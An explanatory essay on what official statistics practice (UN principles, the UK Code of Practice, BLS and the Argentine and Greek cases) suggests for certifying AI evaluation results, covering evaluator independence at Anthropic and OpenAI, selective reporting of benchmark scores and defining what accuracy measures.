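# What official statistics can teach about certifying AI evaluation results and AI-generated claims

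## How statistical offices make their figures credible, and what AI certification needs

Official statistics are figures that a state, or a public body acting for it, publishes under a code of professional standards. Examples include the unemployment rate, inflation, gross domestic product and the census count. The public bodies that produce them, such as the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), are called statistical offices. Their staff choose definitions, collect data from households, firms and government records, turn the data into estimates, and release the estimates to everyone at the same time.

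The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) notes that few users have the resources to verify a statistic, so they rely on the agency's reputation. The US unemployment rate, for example, comes from a monthly survey of 60,000 households, according to BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*. A sceptical reader can't run a survey of that size, and can't re-interview the same households because the agency has promised to keep their identities confidential. An agency can lose its reputation quickly. By 2007, private analysts put Argentina's inflation at up to three times the official rate, and the national office's credibility collapsed (Kroese, 2025, *Instilling Trust through Statistics*). When users do trust an office, people with opposed interests can argue about policy without disputing the figures.

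Most readers also can't check the figures that developers and outside testers publish about what AI systems can do, or the figures that the systems include in their answers to users. One possible remedy is a certificate, which here means any public mark or statement that an output, a process or an institution meets a stated standard. Statistical offices have worked under such standards for decades, with some bad failures, so their practice is a sensible place to look for what an AI certificate would need.

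### The principles and the frameworks built on them

The common source is a two-page set of principles that European statisticians drew up in 1991 and the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. In 2014 the principles became a UN General Assembly resolution, *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*.

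The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics contain ten principles. The first requires offices to compile statistics of practical use and make them available impartially. The second leaves the choice of methods, including how data are presented, to professional judgement. The third requires offices to explain their sources and methods, and the fourth allows them to comment publicly when somebody misuses a figure. The fifth lets them draw on any type of source, provided they weigh quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. The sixth keeps individual data confidential and reserves them for statistical purposes. The last four call for making the laws that govern statistics public, coordinating statistical work within each country, using shared international concepts and cooperating between countries.

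None of this tells an official in charge of a price index what to do on Monday morning. Four frameworks fill in the detail:

- The UN National Quality Assurance Framework governs quality management across a country's whole statistical system, and each country adapts it to its own circumstances.
- The European Statistics Code of Practice governs Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the national authorities that work with it. It has 16 principles and 84 indicators, by the count in STATEC's *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*.
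- The IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* governs how outside experts, or a country itself, assess a particular dataset such as the consumer price index.
- The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) governs everyone who produces official statistics in the UK.

AI auditors might copy how the IMF publishes its assessments. At a government's invitation, an IMF team spends about two weeks going through the framework with the country's officials. The IMF then publishes its summary, its detailed findings and the authorities' reply together, so readers can see where the authorities disagree. It had published about 100 such reports by August 2006.

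These texts do change. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) records that participants at an anniversary event in November 2025 discussed how the next revision of the code could reflect artificial intelligence.

### Five kinds of quality, and one unemployment rate

Statisticians usually judge a figure on several dimensions of quality rather than simply calling it "right", and the names of these dimensions vary a little between frameworks. The European grouping, which Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute's *European Statistics Code of Practice principles* sets out, is typical. Relevance is how well a figure answers its users' questions. Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the true value, and reliability is how close early estimates are to later ones (the IMF gauges this by revisions). Timeliness is the gap between the period measured and the day of publication.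 Coherence is how well figures fit together, and comparability is how safely a reader can compare figures from different places or times. Accessibility is whether people can find and understand the figure.

The US unemployment rate for November 2026 shows why an office can't maximise all five. BLS reported a rate of 4.0% on 4 December.

Statistical offices differ in how quickly they publish. BLS published only four days after the month ended, but its estimate rests on a single month's sample. The UK rate of 4.6% for July to September 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), pools three months and came out on 17 November, nearly seven weeks after the period ended. Other things being equal, pooling makes an estimate steadier, but it also blurs sudden turns. Even with the longer wait, the ONS cautioned that changes to its survey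 made short-term movements less certain.

The US jobs count, published in the same report, shows more plainly that figures released quickly can mislead people who act on them. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that BLS estimated a fall of 6,000 in payroll employment in November and, at the same time, lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs.

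Accuracy also conflicts with accessibility. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, calculated that the unrounded unemployment rate fell by 0.11 percentage points to 4.03%. BLS wrote that the rate had "changed little", and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) kept that phrase. BLS uses this wording because a sample differs from the whole population by chance, so it tests changes at a 90% confidence level before treating them as real. The "dropped to 4%" in the headline of Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) is easier to understand but overstates what the survey can support.

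A statistic must also be relevant to what its users want to know. The unemployment rate is the number of people without work who are looking for it, divided by the labour force, which is those people plus everyone in work. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 4.1%. If one of them gives up looking, 40 out of 999 are unemployed and the rate falls to 4.0%, though nobody has found a job. Rainey thought something like this had happened in November, when the measured labour force shrank by about 178,000. Berger doubted that it was really shrinking. Either way, a user who wants to know how easy it is to find work needs more than the headline rate. BLS could redefine unemployment to include people who have given up looking, which some users would find more relevant, but the new series would not be comparable with the old one.

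The last difficulty is coherence. Unemployment fell in a month when the number of jobs also fell. BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* explains that the two figures come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers. The surveys measure different things and each has its own errors, so their results can differ. Publishing both gives careful readers more information but puzzles other readers.

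One way statistical offices ease the conflict between speed and accuracy is by labelling early products. EU law now has a category of "statistics under development". Offices may publish these without meeting every quality criterion if they make the status clear, according to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics*. The UK has a similar temporary label. Such a category would suit a new AI test whose makers are still finding its faults.

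### The UK Code of Practice

The third edition of the UK Code, published in October 2025, is the most useful of the frameworks for thinking about certificates, because a regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), awards and removes a certificate based on it. The Code rests on three principles, from which ten standards follow. Trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations behind a figure, quality concerns the data and methods, and value concerns whether the figure is useful to the public.

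| Principle | Standard | What producers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 1. Show integrity | Work honestly and objectively, and challenge misuse |
| | 2. Lead responsibly | Make impartial decisions under the authority of a chief statistician or head of profession |
| | 3. Be transparent | Announce release dates in advance and publish at a standard time, usually 9.30am |
| | 4. Manage data responsibly | Keep data secure and be open about their use |
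| Quality | 5. Prioritise quality | Support a culture of learning and improvement |
| | 6. Be rigorous | Use suitable data and sound methods, and check the results throughout |
| | 7. Be open about quality | Explain strengths, limitations and uncertainty prominently |
| Value | 8. Be relevant | Involve users in decisions and respond to them |
| | 9. Be clear | Present figures so that readers interpret them properly |
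| | 10. Be accessible | Make figures freely available to all |

Each standard comes with a list of required practices, many of them mundane. Producers must keep a twelve-month release calendar and a list of who can see the figures before they are final, and they must keep ministers' statements out of the statistical release. Each release must make the status of the statistics clear, including any loss of accreditation. Few outsiders can tell whether a statistician skewed an estimate, so it matters a good deal that anyone can check whether the producer followed simple rules such as publishing on the promised day.

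The Code also treats an accurate statement as misleading if the wider statistical evidence would not support it. A politician who cited the fall to 4.0% as proof of a hiring boom would be quoting a correct figure, but the statement would still be misleading because payrolls shrank in the same month.

The *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), replaces fourteen principles with ten, according to the regulator's summary. Producers must now publish a statement of how they comply. Three further standards cover ministers, press officers and others who use figures in public. Organisations outside government, including companies, can apply the Code voluntarily and join a public register, so an AI evaluator could presumably join too. But organisations join the register on the basis of their own commitment. Readers should give more weight to accreditation,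 the UK certificate for official statistics, because it requires OSR to assess the statistics independently.

### Institution, process or output

A certificate can cover an institution, a process or a single output. For the US unemployment rate, the institution is BLS, the process is the household survey and the processing of its answers, and the output is November's figure of 4.0%. Certifying one doesn't certify the others, because a well-run office or a sound survey can still produce a poor figure in some months, and verifying November's figure reveals little about December's.

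The IMF's framework covers all three, and the European code groups its principles under much the same headings. UK accreditation is harder to place. It formally applies to the output, since OSR accredits particular statistics rather than whole offices, but OSR assesses each series against standards that include leadership and methods. The label then stays on later releases unless OSR removes it, and OSR does not recalculate each month's figure. The label means that the people and methods behind the number passed inspection, which is weaker than a guarantee of the number but far more practical to provide.

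AI already has standards for institutions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, from leadership and planning to continual improvement. A company could meet every requirement and still publish a carelessly produced test score. For processes, *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (2026) offers statistical offices a checklist for AI-assisted methods. Its central requirement is an independent statistical check before an office relies on a method in production.

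*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader scheme, in which outside auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and examine their systems and practices. It also proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which would set out what a reader has to assume to trust a given audit. Such a scheme is needed because developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The UK Code's second and third standards exist to prevent this kind of influence over official statistics.

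### Three things an AI certificate might cover

The simplest candidate for certification is an AI evaluation result, a published measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many of these results come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 412 of 500 programming tasks, or 82.4%, and a rival's model scored 81%. The gap is only seven tasks, which chance could explain. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends using statistical analysis to separate real improvement from random variation, and publishing system outputs and evaluation code so that others can re-score the answers. Statistical offices do something similar when they release anonymised survey records that researchers can use to recompute an estimate. With AI, outsiders can often go further and put the same questions to the same model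 again. They can't do this when the test items or the model are secret, so readers then have to rely on whoever did the measuring.

Some evaluations have no answer key. Suppose a model writes replies to 2,000 medical questions and the evaluator wants to know how many are safe. Having doctors check the replies would be slow and expensive, so the evaluator uses an AI judge, which is an AI model that scores another AI system's outputs. The judge passes 1,820 replies, and the evaluator reports that 91% are safe. But 91% is the share the judge rated safe. Doctors might have passed more or fewer, so a certificate for this result would have to cover the judge's errors as well as the model's.

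An AI-generated claim, by contrast, is a factual statement, often containing a figure, that an AI system writes in answer to a user. For example, someone asks a chatbot about US unemployment in November 2026 and it replies "4.0%, down from 4.1%". That is correct, but the chatbot could instead have given October's rate, the UK's rate or an invented one. Kroese warns that language models can produce plausible but inaccurate economic figures even when given authoritative sources. The reply may have only one reader. It has no release date, and no statistician has approved it. Checking each claim before users see it is hardly feasible, so a certificate would probably have to cover the process the system uses to find and quote its figures.

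## Protecting the measurers from people with a stake in the result

A certificate for a process is worth little if someone with a stake in the result can interfere with the process. A finance minister facing an election, or a company about to launch a model, can often make the result look better without falsifying anything. They can replace the person in charge, change the method, cut the budget, delay a bad figure until it will get less attention, or read it a day early and publish their own account first. Statistical offices use safeguards against each of these tactics, although few offices have all of them.

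### What each safeguard prevents

Rules on appointment and dismissal can protect the head of a statistical office who publishes an unwelcome figure. Canada's chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned in 2010 after the government scrapped the compulsory long census form and implied that his agency supported the change. Canada tightened its rules in 2017, and chief statisticians now serve fixed terms of up to five years and can be removed only for cause. US law gives the BLS commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so a president can end it at any time and for any reason.

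Tenure doesn't help much if a minister can choose the method. A government could, for instance, lower measured inflation by dropping the goods whose prices are rising fastest from the basket. The European code therefore gives the heads of statistical offices sole responsibility for methods and the content and timing of releases. Canadian ministers can issue directives about statistical programmes, but the chief statistician can refuse to act on one until the minister has put it in writing and made it public.

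A statistical office's funding is harder to protect, because legislatures set budgets every year and a cut meant to punish the office looks the same as one meant to save money. A cut seldom changes the current month's figure, but it makes later ones less reliable. The random error in a survey estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an office that cuts its sample by a fifth increases this error by about 12%.

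A release calendar sets publication times in advance. Once a statistical office has announced that it will publish a figure at 9.30 on a particular Tuesday, a minister who wants to hold it back until after an election has to ask for a delay that everyone will notice. The calendar also protects the office from suspicion when a figure happens to come out at a convenient time for the government.

Pre-release access means letting named people see a figure before the public does. Ministers say they need it to answer questions on the day. But they can also use the time to prepare a flattering account, and anyone who hears the figure early can trade on it. President Trump tweeted on 1 June 2018 that he was looking forward to seeing the jobs figures at 8.30. His advisers had received them the evening before. Traders took the tweet as a sign of good news, and bond yields rose more than an hour before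 publication. The ONS ended pre-release access to its own statistics in July 2017, after a newspaper's analysis of market prices suggested that some figures were leaking.

### Argentina's consumer prices

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical office, INDEC. By her account, Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, had demanded the names of the shops in the price sample, and she had refused because Argentine law keeps them secret. The secrecy protects the index, because a government that knows which shops INDEC visits can pressure them to hold down their prices, which lowers the index even if every price collector works honestly.

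After the change of staff, official inflation stayed near 10% a year while most private estimates were 20% or more. Over five years, a pension of 100 pesos that rises with inflation would reach 161 pesos at 10% a year and 249 pesos at 20%, the low end of those private estimates. Argentina had also issued bonds whose value followed the official index, so the government owed its creditors less whenever the index understated inflation.

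Then, in 2011, the government fined private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began publishing an average of those estimates instead. The economist Alberto Cavallo avoided the problem by working from outside the country, collecting prices from a supermarket's website. His data implied inflation of around 20% a year, well over twice the official rate.

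IMF members must give the IMF accurate data. In February 2013 it censured Argentina for failing to do so, the first time it had censured any country. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had replaced INDEC's leadership, stopped publishing the old index and started a new one. An outside body eventually enforced the standard, but it took six years to censure Argentina, and nearly four more passed before the IMF was satisfied.

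Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, lost control over its appointments and methods, and the confidentiality law did not stop a determined minister. INDEC still published the index every month. Outsiders can easily check whether statistics come out on time, but an office under political control can still meet its schedule.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In a stranger case, Greek authorities prosecuted a statistician for figures that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had accepted. Andreas Georgiou took charge of the new Greek statistical authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010 after two decades at the IMF. By then Greece had reported false deficit figures for years, and Eurostat had repeatedly declined to vouch for them. In November 2010 ELSTAT revised the 2009 deficit from the 13.6% of GDP that Greece had reported in April to 15.4%. Much of the increase came from counting loss-making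 public enterprises as part of government, as European rules required. Eurostat published the new figure without reservations.

Critics, including members of ELSTAT's board, accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors brought a felony charge in 2013. Judges dismissed it and higher prosecutors revived it several times before the courts cleared him in 2019. In 2017 an appeal court convicted him of a lesser charge, breach of duty, for sending the revised figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a board vote, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

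The European code makes the head of the statistical office solely responsible for methods and releases, which rules out a vote on the size of a deficit. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Georgiou's trial had been unfair, because Greece's supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer his questions on EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

Some safeguards worked. Georgiou served his full five years, and Eurostat's checks gave outsiders a reason to believe his figures. But he lacked legal protection. Greek judges did not treat the European rule on who decides as limiting the board's powers, and nothing protected him from criminal charges over professional decisions. A successor who has watched this has good reason to choose the method that will annoy the fewest people, even if nobody asks for a different number.

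### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that US employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*).

Trump's stated reason was that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, according to posts reproduced in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). His evidence was that BLS had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in one case and 112,000 in another. But BLS had published both corrections before the election, the larger in August 2024 and the smaller on 1 November, four days before the vote. An agency trying to help Harris would probably not have announced weaker job growth then.

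He also called the latest revision "a major mistake" and complained that the revisions in 2025 had always been downward. BLS revises its payroll figures on a regular schedule because some employers answer late, and the downward revisions continued after McEntarfer left. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the downward revisions published on 7 August 2026 were the largest since those that led to her firing. McEntarfer would also have found it hard to rig the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in 2019, said that a commissioner sees the numbers only after the staff have finished them.

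Stephen Miran, then the top White House economist, offered a more defensible reason. He told Axios that BLS needed "fresh eyes" because huge revisions made the jobs data less reliable, and did not repeat the claim of rigging. Large revisions do make the first figures less useful, but a new commissioner can't make employers reply sooner. The administration had also already disbanded the outside boards that advised BLS on how to collect and analyse its data. Bloom and colleagues note that, as of April 2026, the administration had never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

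The commissioner lacked protection from dismissal, but the rules on appointment worked better. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A career deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the agency for a year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015, by 51 to 47 in a joint vote on dozens of nominees. He told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the supporting research.

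BLS has kept publishing bad news. It reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation, and in December 2026 it announced the loss of 6,000 jobs in November. This is reasonable evidence that nobody is adjusting the headline figures, though it can't rule out subtler pressure.

Staff and funding shortages have done slower damage. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, and that most of the jobs it had advertised were entry-level. BLS has cut the number of consumer prices it collects and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the household survey during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so the US has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in the agency's history. Underfunding began well before Trump, under administrations of both parties, so not all of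 this damage can be treated as punishment.

The staff who choose the methods may also lose some job protection. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a category with weaker protection, because it says their work influences policy. Erica Groshen, who was BLS commissioner from 2013 to 2017, fears that the plan will include statisticians. If it does, Matsumoto's promise that career staff will approve changes would be less reassuring, because those staff would be easier to fire.

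### Putting a price on trust

Groshen also worked with Nicholas Bloom, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain on the best-known attempt to estimate the harm done by the dismissal. They treated it as a natural experiment, comparing the average of the daily Economic Policy Uncertainty index for 25 to 31 July 2025 with its average for 1 to 7 August. The index measures the share of US newspaper articles that contain terms related to economic policy uncertainty. Comparing whole weeks removes the ordinary differences between days of the week.

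The index rose sharply. Bloom and colleagues estimated the lost output using earlier research showing that firms invest less and economies grow more slowly after uncertainty jumps. Under their baseline assumptions, the dismissal implied a loss of roughly $20 billion. The BLS budget for 2025 was $704 million, and they conclude that preserving trust in official statistics yields about $25 for every $1 of that budget.

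The estimate depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the dismissal caused the rise in the index. But the weak jobs report came out the same day, and Trump had announced new tariff rates for dozens of countries the evening before. Either could have prompted many newspaper articles about uncertainty, and a comparison of two weeks can't by itself separate their effects from the dismissal's. The second assumption is that a burst of worried articles about a statistical agency affects output the same way as the earlier shocks researchers have studied, such as financial crises. It might do less harm, since firms could still read the same jobs figures the following month.

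The ratio divides the loss from one episode by one year's spending, so it doesn't mean that an extra dollar for BLS would produce $25. Leaving out every benefit of good statistics except lower uncertainty pushes the estimate down. The authors call it a back-of-the-envelope figure, and Groshen, as a former commissioner, isn't disinterested. If the true loss were a tenth as large, it would still be $2 billion, nearly three times the agency's annual budget.

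### Who controls an AI evaluator

For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalent to dismissal is losing access to the model. The developer owns the model, decides who may examine it and can choose not to invite an evaluator back. Developers have let outsiders test models before release for some years, and OpenAI has done so since GPT-4. In autumn 2026 they also let evaluators work inside the company.

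In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can afford to refuse payment.

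For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

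Anthropic did not stop METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers can see that the two disagree, as they can when the IMF prints a government's reply beside its assessment. But readers of METR's review can't see enough of the evidence to decide who is right.

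OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The most detailed public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI receives the report before release and can ask for redactions. An unredacted copy goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", which is what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

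Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is warier of Goodfire's role, which looks to him much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

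Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Apollo's head of research had said that OpenAI reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

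A public evaluator avoids some of these problems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, so taxpayers fund it. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not specify who could redact or delay its findings. The department created CAISI without a statute of its own, so its director initially lacked even the BLS commissioner's qualified four-year term. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall was the incoming director.

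| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's funders; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | US taxpayers |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Developers, under voluntary agreements |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for any non-public information | OpenAI may request it, for non-public information | Not explained in the 2024 announcement |
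| Who may delay or block | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first, and bars results on internal-only models | Not explained in the 2024 announcement |

A different weakness of CAISI is that its own government has a stake in the results. When CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, the press release included a statement from the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance in AI. The evaluation may have been sound, but the UK Code keeps ministers' statements out of statistical releases because readers can't easily tell whether a politician's enthusiasm affected the analysis.

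Statistical offices also withhold information, for example when a table cell covers so few firms that a reader could work out one firm's sales. But the office applies that rule itself, to every firm, and firms can't choose which cells are withheld. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company being evaluated proposes or makes the redactions. An independent referee with security clearance could decide disputed redactions instead. Until that happens, the right to tell readers that a redaction affected the conclusions is the most valuable term an evaluator can get.

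Advance sight of a report is also easier to justify in AI evaluation than in official statistics. If an evaluator discovers how to get past a model's safeguards, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the problem could help criminals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, asks for time to fix findings before publication. That is reasonable if the period has a fixed limit. Without one, a developer could delay a damaging report until after a launch.

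### Publishing only the best score

A developer can inflate its results without censoring anyone if it can choose which ones to submit. Suppose it trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests them privately and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true ability plus some random error, and the typical size of that error is the standard error. Since the variants are equally good, the highest score belongs to the one with the largest error in its favor.

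The size of the gain follows from the bell curve. If Φ(z) is the probability that one error falls below z standard errors, the probability that all ten do is Φ(z)¹⁰. Under that distribution, the largest error averages 1.54 standard errors. The average is 0.56 with two variants, 1.16 with five, and 2.51 with a hundred, so the first few extra attempts raise it the most.

Suppose ten variants take a test of 500 programming tasks, and each would solve 80% of such tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average, a gain of about 14 tasks from luck alone and twice the seven-task lead between the two rival models in the earlier example.

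The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent. On a fixed test they are partly correlated, because every variant answers the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring variant falls to about 1.1 standard errors.

Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A model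 with a lead that large should win about 64% of its contests against the lower-rated model. The researchers also entered private variants on the real site and found that submitting more of them brought an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

The site's operator, LMArena, replied that it had published its testing policy a year earlier, that any developer could submit models, and that it lists scores only for models that companies release. It called the simulation flawed, arguing that a developer that tries several variants and keeps the one people like best has found a better model rather than one that scored higher by chance.

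LMArena's objection to the simulation has merit. For luck alone to add 100 points, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, far more than expected after thousands of votes. Much of the simulated gain therefore probably reflects real differences between variants. New votes after release also reduce any remaining effect of luck. But this defence holds only if the listed model is the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating that belonged to an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it had released was later ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer.

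An evaluator's contract can also affect which results are published. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal, so OpenAI's decisions about which models to release also determine which results the public can see. Readers of the final report won't know whether the unreleased models did worse.

A developer loses this advantage if it has to name one variant and a publication date before it sees any scores. Its expected gain from luck is then zero, because an unlucky error is as likely to be published as a lucky one. A developer that needs to compare variants first can still do so, provided it discloses how many it tried and tests the chosen one again on new questions. A certifier should ask for a dated record of the commitment, because a promise to publish made after the scores are in does not prevent the developer from selecting a favorable result.

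## Defining what is measured and counting every source of error

A developer that commits in advance to one model and one publication date still has to say what the score will measure. Statistical offices decide this before they collect any data. They define the exact quantity that a figure should estimate, called the estimand, because nobody can say how far off an estimate is without first defining what it estimates.

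### What "the unemployment rate" means

To measure the US unemployment rate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to choose a population, a period and a definition of unemployment. Its *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines the population as people aged 16 or over, except those on active duty in the armed forces and those living in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The period is one week a month, generally the week that contains the 12th. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work that week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job that week, have been available for work, and have made at least one active effort to find a job in the four weeks ending with that week. People on temporary layoff don't have to search. Active efforts include sending out a CV but not reading job adverts.

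The same interviews would give a different unemployment rate under a different definition. BLS publishes six versions, labelled U-1 to U-6, of which U-3 is the official rate. Suppose 960 people are in work and 40 are unemployed, so the official rate is 4.0%. Five more people want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them, and another five have stopped for other reasons, such as childcare. Thirty of the 960 work part time only because they can't get full-time hours. Adding the first five people gives a U-4 rate of 45 out of 1,005, or 4.5%. Adding the second five as well gives a U-5 rate of 5.0%, and also counting the 30 part-timers gives a U-6 rate of 7.9%. All four rates can be correct, but a user who quotes one as if it were another will be wrong.

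### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar tasks

AI developers often report "accuracy" without defining it this carefully. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of the word in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

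Suppose a model attempts a benchmark of 500 programming tasks several times and solves the same 400 each time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no sampling error, because the evaluator has tried every task and the results never varied. But the benchmark's makers could have written a different 500 tasks, and the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the 80% has the standard error calculated earlier for a test of this size, about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

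The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can determine whether one model beats another. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully say its model did better on these questions, with little evidence that it would do better on a new set.

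Evaluators can also learn whether they need more questions or more attempts at the same ones. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, the models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but their performance varied more across questions. New questions would therefore do relatively more to steady the score on the table task, and repeated attempts would do relatively more on the logic task.

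Generalized accuracy still depends on what "similar" means. BLS can draw its sample from a list of addresses, but nobody has a list of every possible programming task, and benchmark makers seldom choose their items at random. The standard error of 1.8 points assumes that the 500 tasks behave like a random draw from some larger set. Even a benchmark's difficulty labels can be a poor guide to its contents. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

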